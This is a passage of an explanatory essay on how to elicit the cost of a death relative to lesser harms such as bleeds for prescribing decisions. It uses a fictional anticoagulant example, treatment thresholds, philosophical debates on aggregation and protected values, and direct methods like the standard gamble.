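# How to elicit the cost of a death and other rare, serious outcomes for medical decisions

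## How a prescribing decision depends on the cost of a death

Eliciting the cost of a death means using people's judgements to put a number on how bad a death is compared with a lesser harm, such as a bleed that leaves no lasting disability. The number can be a ratio rather than an amount of money, as in "one death is as bad as six such bleeds". Some drugs save many patients but kill a few others, so anyone who decides which patients should get such a drug relies on a number like this, even if they never write it down.

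Eliciting the cost of a death is part of medical decision analysis, which treats a clinical choice as a comparison of probabilities and values. *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* (Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, 1999) traces the central idea of decision analysis to Bernoulli in the eighteenth century, Laplace in the nineteenth, and von Neumann and Morgenstern in the 1940s. Medical researchers took it up seriously in the early 1970s. Health economists, psychologists and computer scientists have since developed several ways to elicit the values: asking people directly, offering them choices between treatments, and studying decisions they have already made.

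### One patient and one drug

Atrial fibrillation is the most common heart rhythm disorder. It affects 2 to 4% of adults worldwide and raises the risk of stroke up to fivefold (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Patient preferences for stroke prevention treatments in atrial fibrillation in Asia*). These strokes occur when clots form in the heart and travel to the brain. Anticoagulants are drugs that prevent clots, but they also cause bleeds because the body needs clotting to stop bleeding.

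A doctor must decide whether to prescribe an anticoagulant to a 74-year-old man with atrial fibrillation. The man and his figures are fictional. Over three years, the drug would lower his risk of death by 1 percentage point, and his risks of severe disability and of mild or moderate disability by 1.5 points each. It would raise his risk of a non-disabling event by 8 points. Wang and colleagues use "non-disabling event" for minor bleeds, major bleeds that leave no disability (such as a haemorrhage in the gut), and strokes and heart attacks that do not disable.

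Among 100 patients just like him, the drug prevents one death and three disabilities and causes eight non-disabling events. Two doctors could agree on all these numbers and still disagree about whether to prescribe the drug, because the numbers don't measure how much worse a death is than a bleed.

### From risks to a decision

The probability of an outcome, here, is the share of patients like this one who would have it within three years. Its cost is a number for how bad it is. The expected loss of a choice is the sum, over the possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its cost:

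expected loss = (probability of death × cost of death) + (probability of severe disability × cost of severe disability) + …

The better choice is the one with the lower expected loss. To compare two choices the doctor needs only the differences between their risks. A fall in the risk of death from 6% to 5% changes the sum by exactly as much as a fall from 3% to 2%, which is why the man's starting risks do not appear above. (This is an assumption of the method, and plenty of people do not feel that way about their own risks.)

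We now set the cost of a death at 1 and take the other costs from Wang and colleagues' survey of patients with atrial fibrillation in East Asia: 0.36 for a severe disability, 0.25 for a mild or moderate one and 0.18 for a non-disabling event. Multiplying each change in risk by the cost of that outcome gives an amount in death-equivalents, where one death-equivalent is any amount of harm that counts as much as one death.

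| Outcome | Change per 100 patients | Cost (death = 1) | Death-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 fewer | 1 | 1.000 saved |
| Severe disability | 1.5 fewer | 0.36 | 0.540 saved |
| Mild or moderate disability | 1.5 fewer | 0.25 | 0.375 saved |
| Non-disabling event | 8 more | 0.18 | 1.440 added |

The drug prevents 1.915 death-equivalents per 100 patients and causes 1.44 through bleeding, so the doctor should prescribe it. This conclusion depends on counting the disabilities the drug prevents, because the one death prevented contributes only 1.0, which would not outweigh the bleeding.

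### Why only ratios matter

Suppose someone counts a death as 1,000, a severe disability as 360, and so on down the list. The savings become 1,915 and the added harm 1,440, and the decision is the same. Multiplying every cost by the same number, or converting them all into dollars, changes both sides of the comparison in proportion. So people only have to say how bad a death is relative to something else.

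With these weights, a death is as bad as about 5.6 non-disabling events (1 divided by 0.18). If a death is instead worth k non-disabling events, and the two disabilities stay at 0.36 and 0.25 of a death, the drug prevents harm worth 1.915 × k non-disabling events and adds harm worth 8. These are equal when k is 8 / 1.915, or about 4.2, so the doctor ought to withhold the drug if a death is worth fewer than about 4.2 non-disabling events. This is the same as giving a non-disabling event a weight of more than 0.239 of a death. The survey's 95% interval for that weight, 0.14 to 0.22, is just below this threshold.

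The flip point also depends on which other ratios change with the cost of a death. If the survey's values for the disabilities relative to non-disabling events (2 and about 1.4 times as bad) are right and only its value for death is wrong, the disabilities keep their value when the cost of a death falls. The doctor should then go on prescribing until a death is worth fewer than about 2.9 non-disabling events. Anyone who claims that a decision is safe down to some cost of a death therefore has to say which other ratios they held fixed.

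A clinic that prescribes to every patient like this one acts as if a death is worse than 4.2 non-disabling events, even if it has never discussed the question, and a clinic that never prescribes acts as if a death is less bad than that. Rules that look neutral also imply a cost. Counting all adverse events equally favors withholding the drug, since it prevents four and causes eight, but this gives a death the same cost as a minor bleed. Counting only deaths clearly favors the drug, but gives a severe disability a cost of zero. The doctor must still decide whether to prescribe, even though some people object that no number of bleeds can be weighed against a death.

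*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) examines recommendations for patients who have already had a clot in a vein. Many guidelines class a five-year risk of another clot above 30% as high, 15% as intermediate and 3% or less as low, but their panels typically do not show how they calculated such thresholds. The paper cites one notable exception, the ninth edition of the American College of Chest Physicians' guidelines, whose panel stated that it gave a serious bleed and a recurrent clot equal importance.

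### The treatment threshold

The example so far assumes that the diagnosis is certain. Often it isn't, and the doctor may leave a sick patient untreated or treat a well one. In 1975 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a formula for the probability of disease above which she should treat. The formula uses two quantities, measured in the same units. The benefit, B, is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it, after subtracting the harm from side effects. The harm, H, is how much worse off a well patient is with treatment than without it.

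If the patient is sick with probability p, treating him brings an average gain of p × B and an average loss of (1 − p) × H. The doctor should be indifferent when these are equal:

p × B = (1 − p) × H, which gives p = H / (H + B).

The treatment threshold is the probability of disease above which treating has the lower expected loss. Any yes-or-no treatment decision has four costs, one for each combination of what the doctor does and whether the patient has the disease. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove that if a right decision always has a lower cost than a wrong one, these four costs reduce to a single number between 0 and 1, and the best rule is to treat whenever the probability of disease reaches that number. This number is H / (H + B), where H is the harm of treating a patient without the disease and B is the benefit of treating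 a patient who has it.

Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, considers whether to treat a patient who may have a clot in a deep vein. Untreated, a patient with the clot has a 10% chance of dying from it, and treatment with an anticoagulant cuts the risk of death to 2%. A patient without the clot has a 1% risk of a fatal bleed if treated and no risk otherwise. The benefit B is therefore 8 percentage points, the harm H is 1, and the threshold is 1/9, or 11.1%. Habbema then varies the benefit from 5 to 15 times the harm, which gives thresholds between roughly 6% and 16%. He suggests that considerations other than short-term mortality become more important within that range.

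Habbema counts only deaths in both the harm and the benefit of treatment, so the cost of a death cancels out. It matters once a lesser harm is included. Suppose we add to his figures five non-fatal bleeds per 100 treated patients, sick or well, and count each bleed as 0.18 of a death. This adds 0.9 to the harm and subtracts 0.9 from the benefit, so the threshold rises to 1.9 / 9, or 21%. If each bleed counts as only 0.05 of a death, the threshold is 14%.

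The same formula applies to the man with atrial fibrillation. If his heart tracing is ambiguous, he may not have the condition, in which case we assume the drug would give him all of the extra non-disabling events and none of the protection. Then H is 1.44 and B is 1.915 − 1.44, or 0.475, so the doctor should treat only if she is at least 75% sure of the diagnosis. If the costs of a death and of the disabilities both double relative to a non-disabling event, the required probability drops to 38%.

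When a further test is available, the doctor needs two thresholds instead of one. Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived them in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. In Habbema's example the test is venography, an X-ray of the veins that settles the diagnosis but carries a 0.2% risk of death. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of a clot is below 2.5%, order the test if it is between 2.5% and 80%, and treat without testing if it is above 80%.

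### Reading a cost ratio off a threshold

The formula can also be rearranged to calculate the cost ratio from a treatment threshold p, giving B / H = (1 − p) / p. The cost ratio is the cost of failing to treat a sick patient divided by the cost of treating a well one. If a hospital treats everyone with at least a 2% probability of disease, the ratio is 0.98 / 0.02, which implies that a missed case is 49 times as bad as a needless treatment.

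Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests routinely convert a risk threshold into a ratio of how bad the two possible mistakes are. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008) gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. For him, a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026) gives a ratio of about 19 for a threshold of 5%. A cut-off of 50%, a natural default for software that sorts patients into two groups, implies that the two mistakes are equally bad, as *ΔCt-informed, calibrated logistic regression accurately attributes mecA in Staphylococcus aureus-positive wound specimens* (2026) acknowledges about its own model for spotting resistant bacteria. A cut-off may also have been chosen for convenience.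 *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025) describes how guideline writers favour memorable round numbers, and how a threshold in the wrong place exposes patients to extra risk.

A ratio of 49 to 1 compares two mistakes. To get the cost of a death from it, we also need to know how much each mistake raises the risk of death. Suppose that leaving a sick patient untreated adds 10 percentage points to his risk of death and does him no other harm, while treating a well patient gives him one miserable night in hospital. Then a tenth of a death is as bad as 49 such nights, and a death is as bad as 490. If leaving the sick patient untreated added only 1 point to his risk of death, the same ratio would make a death as bad as 4,900 nights.

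There is also a way to misuse the formula. It assumes that having the disease is one thing and suffering its consequences is another. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that in preventive treatment the two are easily confused, because the "disease" a doctor has in mind may be the very event the drug is there to prevent. They take figures from a trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban in patients who had already had a clot. Another clot struck 7.1% of patients on placebo and 1.3% of those on the drug, a relative reduction of 81%, and the authors put the added risk of bleeding at 4.8%. Plugging the risk of another clot in twice, once as the disease and once as its consequence, produces an absurd threshold of 83%. The correct approach treats the patient's tendency to clot as certain and asks how high his risk of another clot must be:

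threshold risk = (cost of a bleed relative to a clot × added risk of bleeding) / relative reduction in clots.

If a bleed is exactly as bad as a clot, this comes to 5.9%. If a bleed is three-quarters as bad, as most patients report, it is 4.4%. Some patients would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, and for them it is 0.3%. All three figures use the same trial data, so the difference of about twentyfold comes from one value judgement about how bad a bleed is compared with a clot.

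The man with the clear diagnosis of atrial fibrillation is in this second situation. If the drug cuts everyone's risks of death and disability by the same proportion and causes the same number of non-disabling events in everyone, it is not worthwhile for patients whose risks of death and disability are below about three-quarters of his.

### Asking people and watching them

A stated preference comes from answers to hypothetical questions. For example, the doctor might say that she would accept up to six non-disabling events to prevent one death. A revealed preference is inferred from actual decisions. We can use the doctor's records to find the level of risk at which she starts to prescribe, then calculate the cost of a death that would explain that threshold.

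Asking people about their values and observing their decisions may give different answers. Wang and colleagues concede that every stated-preference method is open to hypothetical bias, the tendency of people to answer differently when their answers have no real consequences. Laidlaw and Russell add that people may judge a risk they read about differently from one they have lived with, and that in many settings nobody can be questioned, so they prefer to observe decisions. But observation works only on hard cases. If a doctor treats patients who are certainly sick and doesn't treat patients who are certainly well, her threshold for treatment could lie anywhere between 0 and 100%, and we can't infer her values from her records.

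Decisions also depend on things other than the costs of their outcomes. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015), in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, note that real decision-makers routinely depart from the theory behind the threshold, often because of emotion or intuition. Fujii and Osaki (2018), in *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions*, model the effect of regret. In their numerical example, the benefit of treating a sick patient is 0.45 and the harm of treating a well one is 0.2, so a person who feels no regret should accept treatment once the probability of disease reaches about 31%. Someone with the same values who does feel regret accepts it from about 20%. An observer unaware of the regret would infer a cost ratio of 4 from that behaviour, when the person's actual ratio is 2.25. The example doesn't settle whether regret is a bias to remove or a harm that deserves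 its own cost.

### What the doctor believes and what she values

A doctor who declines to prescribe for the man with atrial fibrillation may agree with the survey's weights but disagree about what the drug does. She might believe that it causes 11 extra events per 100 patients instead of 8, in which case the harm it causes comes to 1.98, more than the 1.915 it prevents. Or she might accept the 8 extra events but believe that the drug prevents half a death per 100 patients instead of a whole one. The harm it prevents then falls to 1.415, just under the 1.44 it causes. Either belief would justify her refusal, so the refusal alone doesn't show that she thinks a death is worth fewer than 4.2 non-disabling events.

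A single prescribing decision depends on both the doctor's beliefs about what will happen and her values about how bad it would be, and nobody can separate the two by looking at that decision alone. Laidlaw and Russell avoid this problem by assuming that the doctor and the observer both know the true probabilities. That is a strong assumption for rare events, because one doctor may see only a handful of them in a career.

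The distinction between a risk and a judgement of how bad an outcome is matters because a trial can show a doctor that she has the bleeding risk wrong, but not that a non-disabling event is really 0.18 times as bad as a death. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, make a similar point about graphs that plot the usefulness of a medical test against the treatment threshold. They want the threshold axis labelled "preference". A questionnaire can separate risks from judgements by supplying the risks and asking only for the judgement, although respondents may not believe the risks they read.

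### The steps of the task

Someone who wants to put a cost of a death into a prescribing decision has the following to do, in roughly this order:

1. List the treatments on offer and every outcome serious enough to affect the choice. Describe the lesser harm that will serve as the measure of a death closely enough that two people would picture the same thing.
2. Estimate the probability of each outcome under each treatment, from trials and patient records, and keep these estimates apart from anyone's values.
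3. Decide whose values should count: the patient's, the doctor's, or those of some wider group.
4. Obtain the cost ratios, by direct questions, by choices between treatments, by comparisons of whole decision rules, or from past decisions.
5. Check the answers for the mistakes people make with very small risks, for instance by putting the same question in a different form.
6. Where people disagree, settle whether to combine their answers or keep them separate.
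7. Work out the expected losses and find the cost of a death at which the decision flips. If all the plausible answers fall on one side of it, more precision will not change the prescription.
8. Write the ratio into the decision rule where doctors and patients can see it, and revise it when they have good reason to disagree.

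## Whether a death can be weighed against lesser harms

The calculation for the man with atrial fibrillation counted a death as being as bad as about 5.6 non-disabling events. Many people reject any such figure. Some object to trading a risk of death for a small benefit, even when the same person takes the risk and gets the benefit. Others object to adding up small harms to many people until they outweigh one person's death. A doctor prescribing for a single patient has to answer the first objection but can mostly ignore the second.

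### The continuity axiom

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, which is equivalent to minimising expected loss. One of these axioms is continuity. If outcome A is better than B, and B is better than C, continuity requires some probability p, above 0 and below 1, at which B for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

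Now put death in the place of C. Let A be three years without harm, and B the same three years with one non-disabling event. If A costs nothing and q = 1 − p is the risk of death in the gamble, then

cost of the event = q × cost of a death, so cost of a death / cost of the event = 1 / q.

Someone who would accept at most a 1 in 1,000 risk of death to avoid the event treats death as 1,000 times as bad as the event. Someone who would accept no risk at all violates the axiom, and no finite number can express how much worse she considers death.

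This formula casts doubt on the weights used so far. If a non-disabling event is 0.18 of a death, the man should be indifferent between having the event for certain and an 18% chance of dying. Probably few people would accept that risk of death to avoid a bleed that heals. Either the weight is too high, or people do not treat an 18% risk as eighteen times as bad as a 1% risk. If the weight is too high, correcting it would not change this man's decision, because a lower weight for bleeds only strengthens the case for the drug.

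The textbook objection to continuity uses a trivial gain. Let A be an ordinary evening at home with an extra five pounds, B the same evening without the money, and C death. Continuity implies that some risk of death is worth taking for the five pounds, and many people feel that no such risk is. The usual reply is that people take such risks all the time, for example by driving to the shops for something they could do without. *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, 2005) gives the examples of crossing a busy street to hunt for a bargain and leaving a seat belt undone.

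Arrhenius and Rabinowicz argue that the fact that people take these risks does not show that refusing them would be unreasonable. They find it more troubling that a person who refuses every tiny risk gives up a great deal over a lifetime, perhaps to avoid a total risk that is still very small. But they suggest that this objection can also be answered, because refusing a single risk can be reasonable even if a general policy of refusing is not.

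A clinic can't use that answer, because a prescribing rule applies to many patients. Suppose a tablet spares each patient a week of nausea and kills one patient in ten million. Withholding it from one patient seems cautious, but a rule that withholds it from ten million patients leaves them with a total of about 190,000 years of nausea to prevent one expected death.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also prove that it is hard to accept small trades and reject large ones. Their argument works like this when applied to medical harms. Suppose a patient makes three judgements:

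- A certain bruise is exactly as bad as a 1% chance of a serious bleed and a 99% chance of no harm.
- A certain serious bleed is exactly as bad as a 1% chance of severe disability and a 99% chance of a bruise.
- A certain severe disability is exactly as bad as a 1% chance of death and a 99% chance of a serious bleed.

If we replace the serious bleed in the first gamble with the gamble that is equally bad, and then replace the disability in the same way, the certain bruise is exactly as bad as a one-in-a-million chance of death. A patient who rejects this conclusion must reject one of the three judgements, the rule that equally bad outcomes can replace each other in a gamble, or the rule that "equally bad" carries over from one comparison to the next. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call giving up the last rule a desperate measure, and suspect that the fault lies in the small steps, each of which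 looks harmless on its own. But then the patient has to say which step fails, and anyone who has agreed to a general anaesthetic for an operation to relieve pain has already accepted some risk of death to escape a lesser harm.

### Putting deaths first

Lexical priority is one rule under which no amount of lesser harm can outweigh a death. The doctor picks the treatment with the fewest expected deaths and considers everything else only to break ties. The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letters of two words matter only if their first letters match.

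Suppose the man could instead take a tablet that prevents one more death per ten million patients like him than his anticoagulant does, but prevents none of the disabilities. Under lexical priority, he should take that tablet, even though 300,000 of those ten million patients would be left with disabilities that the anticoagulant would have prevented.

If lesser harms counted only when two treatments had the same risk of death, they would hardly ever affect a prescription. The risks are almost never exactly equal, and a difference of one in ten million would be enough to decide the choice. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *VNM expected utility theory* concludes that such secondary preferences "may as well not exist".

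Nobody could measure such a difference either. If a drug kills none of n patients, we can be 95% confident only that its risk of causing death is below about 3/n. Ruling out a risk of one in ten million would therefore take about thirty million patients with no deaths from the drug. With less data, the choice between two drugs would depend on noise in the estimates.

If a doctor changes the rule to ignore small differences, say those below 10 deaths per million, it can leave no best drug to prescribe. Suppose drugs X, Y and Z kill 0, 8 and 16 patients per million, and each causes less nausea than the one before. Y ranks above X, because the difference in deaths is too small to count and Y causes less nausea. Z ranks above Y for the same reason. But X ranks above Z, because a difference of 16 does count.

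### Adding up harms to different people

The survey weights let eight bleeds in eight patients outweigh the death of a ninth. Some philosophers think that such sums have no moral meaning. In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) imagines that he owns a supply of a life-saving drug. One person needs all of it to survive, while five others need a fifth each. Most people would save the five, on the grounds that five deaths are worse than one. Taurek asks for whom they are worse. Each outcome is worse for those who die in it, and nobody suffers five deaths. If he had no special tie to any of the six, Taurek would toss a coin to give them all an even chance, and he would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty. He also thinks that many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone.

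Taurek supports this with a case in which a person can save either his own arm or a stranger's life. He thinks the person may save his arm, and that a third party may then make the same choice on his behalf. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, questions the second step. He asks whether we might have a duty to save the life even if the arm's owner does not, an obvious difference being that the arm is not ours. If people may give their own interests extra weight, it doesn't follow that a doctor choosing between two strangers may give extra weight to the interests of one of them.

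Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that enough mild headaches outweigh a death. He starts with smaller harms: many mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, and many sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle. Further up the scale, some number of mutilations is worse than one death. If "worse than" is transitive, these comparisons together imply that some finite number of headaches is worse than a death. Anyone who accepts transitivity but rejects this conclusion must identify a harm of which one case is worse than any number of cases of the next harm down. Norcross thinks death is the most likely candidate, but doubts that anyone could believe one death to be worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe.

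Norcross adds that most people already accept some deaths for the sake of convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives each year, and its main drawback would be slower journeys, yet few people think the country is obliged to impose it. One objection is that keeping a higher limit only lets people die, whereas the headache case involves killing someone to relieve headaches. Norcross answers that this distinction helps only if killing one person is worse than letting any number die, not just ten or a hundred times worse than letting one die. The distinction matters in medicine because a doctor may feel more responsible for a fatal bleed caused by her prescription than for a fatal stroke she failed to prevent.

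Limited aggregation lies between these positions. It holds that only harms of roughly comparable seriousness may be added together. Bertram's *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006) quotes a well-known example from Thomas Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, receiving extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. Bertram doubts that this matches commonly held moral convictions. Zhang's *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (2024) reports that Scanlon later wrote that he had not thought he had solved the problem of aggregation.

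Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, gives a procedure for limited aggregation to explain why many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than one person from death, but would save that one person rather than spare any number a very minor harm. *On Limited Aggregation* sets out his steps. Each person with something at stake has a claim to help, which is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim against it. The decision-maker drops the irrelevant claims and satisfies the greatest sum of the rest.

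If 100 patients like the man had competing claims of this kind, the category "non-disabling event" would be too broad, since it covers both minor bleeds and haemorrhages that put people in hospital. Suppose five of the eight extra events were minor bleeds, too slight to count against a death. The other three, at 0.18 each, come to 0.54 death-equivalents, instead of 1.44 for all eight. The drug prevents 1.915 death-equivalents, so the doctor should still prescribe it, but for other patients leaving out minor bleeds could reverse the decision. It would therefore help to ask about minor and major bleeds separately.

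### When one patient bears both the risk and the benefit

The man with atrial fibrillation has both the extra risk of a non-disabling event and the lower risk of death, so he is not being asked to die for other people's convenience. A bad result would be worse for him, which answers Taurek's question. Nobody else has a competing claim, so there is no need to toss a coin to treat people equally or to set aside some claims as irrelevant.

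John Broome's *Weighing Lives* (2004) examines how to combine the good of different people into one ranking of outcomes. According to *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, however, he holds that people may balance benefits against burdens within a single life, but that it is unfair to outweigh one person's claim with another's, because each claim is owed to a particular person. On this view, the doctor may weigh the man's bleeds against the same man's risk of death.

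The objection to continuity still applies because it doesn't involve other people. A patient can insist that no benefit to himself is worth any risk of death. Norcross's chain also still has some force, because its steps can involve harms to one person, as in the example of the bruise and the bleed.

The objection to adding across people also applies when a clinic writes one rule for patients whose risks differ. If everyone over 70 gets the drug, those with little chance of a stroke face the risk of bleeding while others get most of the benefit. Even when everyone's risk is the same, some people will be harmed. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, discusses a vaccine that would protect 100 million children from a serious but non-fatal disease and give each a one-in-a-million risk of death. About 100 children would die. On an ex ante view, which judges each child's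 prospects beforehand, vaccination is right if it improves those prospects for every child. On an ex post view, which looks at who ends up harmed, vaccination is much harder to defend, because someone is almost certain to die so that others can avoid a lesser illness. Francis finds this a persuasive objection to the ex post view but not a decisive one, because the children who die did not in fact benefit.

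Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, uses the small risks people accept for themselves to argue that enough headaches can outweigh a death. He holds that one death is better than giving five million people a one-in-a-million risk of death each, which would kill five on average. If each of the five million would rather run that risk than have a headache for a day, then five million risks are better than five million headaches. By transitivity, one death is also better than five million headaches. A person who accepts the trade for herself but insists that headaches can never outweigh a death has to reject another step in the argument.

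### Known and unknown victims

A doctor knows the man by name, but the patients a prescribing rule will save or kill are statistical persons. She can predict roughly how many there will be, but not who they will be.

The ex ante view, which compares the risks each person faces, can favour saving one person over saving 800. Francis imagines a lottery that will pick 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die, and a choice between saving those 800 and saving one Californian, Ted. Each New Yorker faces a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, while Ted faces certain death. If tiny risks are irrelevant beside certain death, the ex ante view favours saving Ted. Francis takes this as a decisive reason to reject the standard version of the view.

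Norcross agrees that not knowing the victims makes no moral difference. He imagines a president who will spare one of two condemned prisoners, using a computer that picks one with a truly random number. The vice-president unplugs the computer, and both prisoners die. Nobody can know which prisoner would have lived, yet the vice-president's act is as bad as killing one person. Norcross grants that knowing who the victim is affects people's feelings, as when many people donate to help one child shown on television. The same respondent may therefore give a death one cost when asked about a named patient and another when asked about "1 in 10,000 patients".

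### When people have no settled preference

A patient who can't choose between two treatments may find them equally bad, or he may have no view about which is worse. Norcross defines two options as incomparable when neither is better and they are not roughly equal. The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test that later writers call the small-improvement argument. Suppose a patient can't choose between a tablet that leaves him breathless and an operation with a 1 in 500 risk of death, and the risk then falls to 1 in 510. If he had been exactly indifferent, this slight improvement should make him choose the operation. If he still can't choose, the options weren't equal for him.

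Ruth Chang, another philosopher, argues that some such pairs are comparable because they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The difference matters in theory because parity allows a reasoned choice and incomparability seems not to, but it is hard to tell from a questionnaire which of the two applies. The patient might also be unsure, and might settle on an answer after a day's thought.

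In all these cases the person asking should record a range. She can raise and lower the risk until the patient firmly chooses one option at one limit and the other option at the other, then write down both limits and why he hesitates between them. Forcing a choice would produce a precise number that he might not give again next week. For the man with atrial fibrillation, the preferred option changes when a death is as bad as about 4.2 non-disabling events, if the weight of a disabling event relative to death stays the same. If his range is 6 to 50, the drug is still the better option throughout, even though the range is very wide. If his range is 3 to 10, it includes 4.2, so he and his doctor need to talk the choice over.

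### Refusing to answer

Some people refuse to weigh a death against lesser harms. In 1997 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca introduced the term "protected value" for a value that a person says must not be traded for any amount of anything else. In five experiments they asked people about a range of actions, including whether any benefit could justify each one. When people treated a value as protected, they also tended to say that the amount of harm made no difference, that they had a duty to uphold the value whatever others did, and that the thought of violating it made them angry. They were also more likely to deny that a trade-off was necessary. Baron and Spranca explain protected values as coming from rules about what one may do rather than from judgements about outcomes.

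Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied how people judge someone who makes such a trade. In an experiment published in 2000, some participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars either on a liver transplant to save a young boy or on other hospital needs. Tetlock calls this a taboo trade-off because it sets a sacred value against a secular one, such as money. Other participants read about a tragic trade-off, in which the administrator could save only one of two boys. The researchers varied what he chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought. Participants thought better of him for taking his time over the tragic trade-off but worse of him for taking his time over the taboo one, even if he ended up saving the boy.

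Careful answers are hard to get because a respondent who stops to weigh a death against lesser harms may feel that he is already doing wrong, so a refusal may be a reaction to the question itself. In support of this, Baron and Sarah Leshner reported in 2000 that many people relaxed their protected values after thinking of counterexamples, and were more willing to accept a trade when the harm was small and unlikely. But people also normally improve their moral rules by revising them after a counterexample, so the finding doesn't show that the original refusals were insincere.

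There is also evidence that people hold views that a finite cost of a death would misrepresent. *How Do People Balance Death Against Lesser Burdens?* (Voorhoeve and Luptakova, 2021) reports how a representative sample of 389 people in the UK responded to dilemmas about health priorities. The views of an overwhelming majority did not fit standard principles, under which enough very minor burdens can outweigh a death. (Luptakova and Voorhoeve's chapter on the survey gives toenail fungus as an example.) But half of the respondents also did not always put the more severe harm first when the numbers of people were equal and the difference in harm was substantial. Limited aggregation would not explain that, so part of the mismatch with the standard principles must come from something else.

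In *Balancing small against large burdens*, Voorhoeve gives one explanation that would debunk the common opinion that saving a life comes before any number of minor cures, and another that would vindicate it. He suggests that better surveys and moral argument could help decide between them. Varying the lesser harm can help show why a person refuses to weigh it against a death. If she refuses for headaches but not for paraplegia, her view resembles Voorhoeve's procedure. If she refuses every comparison, even between one death and two deaths, she may be objecting to the exercise. Comparing a death with another health harm instead of with money also removes one source of offence.

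A refusal should be recorded as a refusal, with the person's reason. Leaving it out would make the group look more willing to trade than it is, and entering it as an infinite cost would let one person dominate any average. Often the refusal won't affect the decision. Someone who puts preventing deaths above everything else should want the man to have the drug, because it lowers his risk of death. The hard cases are drugs that relieve suffering but occasionally kill. A doctor who declines to name a cost still has to decide whether to prescribe them, just as a regulator in the United States that has stopped pricing some deaths still has to decide what to regulate.

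### Whether preferences are the right target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises a broader objection. Work on making AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values, known as AI alignment, usually represents those values as preferences that a single number can summarise. The paper argues that this assumes people can rank every pair of options, which they can't when their values are incommensurable. People also construct preferences from reasons and values, often while answering, so preferences are a poor foundation for deciding how AI systems should act. Some preferences may not even be acceptable, since expected utility theory puts no limit on what someone may prefer. The paper proposes instead that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, negotiated by the people affected. On this view, software that prescribes should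 meet the standard of a good prescriber, whatever costs a survey produces.

The best reply is that even a good prescriber has to decide whom to treat. Any standard precise enough for software to apply must set a cut-off for who gets the anticoagulant, and that cut-off, like any prescribing rule, implies a cost of a death. People negotiating the standard would do better to see that number before they agree to it. They can use elicited costs as evidence for where to set the cut-off, and reject any that rest on a mistake or on contempt for some patients.

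Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learning a single measure of value in narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on a common scale, and they suggest using intervals instead of single numbers where preferences are incomplete. Choosing whether to give one patient an anticoagulant is a very narrow task, but an interviewer has to find out whether the patient is willing to use a common scale. If he firmly refuses, that condition is not met. The software could then show him and his doctor the risks of each option and the cost of a death at which the recommendation would change, and leave the choice to them.

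## Asking directly about risk, time and money

When a doctor asks how many times worse a death is than a bleed, even a patient who is willing to put both on one scale can say "ten" or "a thousand" and lose nothing either way. Most direct methods therefore ask him to imagine giving up something, such as safety, years of life or money, to avoid a lesser harm. The interviewer changes the amount until the patient finds the options equally good, and a formula converts that amount into a cost.

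### The standard gamble

The interviewer describes a health state, such as severe disability for the rest of the patient's life, and offers an imaginary treatment that will either restore him to full health or kill him at once. She starts with a risk of death he will probably accept, such as 1%, then tries one he will probably refuse, such as 90%. She keeps alternating between low and high risks, bringing them closer together, until he finds taking the treatment and living in the health state equally good.

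Suppose this happens at 36%. Full health costs nothing, so

cost of severe disability = (0.36 × cost of a death) + (0.64 × 0) = 0.36 × cost of a death.

A death is then about 2.8 times as bad as a severe disability, which is the weight used so far for the man with atrial fibrillation.

Some people think severe disability is worse than death, and for them the interviewer has to change the question. The patient now chooses between certain death and a treatment that leaves him either in full health or severely disabled. If he is indifferent when the chance of full health is 20%, a death is 0.8 times as bad as the disability, so the disability is 1.25 times as bad as a death. An interviewer who asks only the first version of the question can never record a disability as worse than death.

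The standard gamble suits prescribing because the outcomes of a prescription are also uncertain. The formula is exact for anyone who obeys the axioms of expected utility, but people tend to distort probabilities.

### The time trade-off

The time trade-off avoids probabilities altogether. The interviewer tells the patient that he has ten years left to live with a severe disability, and asks how many years in full health would be just as good. She varies the number until he is indifferent. If he settles on 6.4 years, he would give up 3.6 of his ten years to escape the disability. Immediate death would take all ten, so

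cost of severe disability / cost of a death = (10 − 6.4) / 10 = 0.36.

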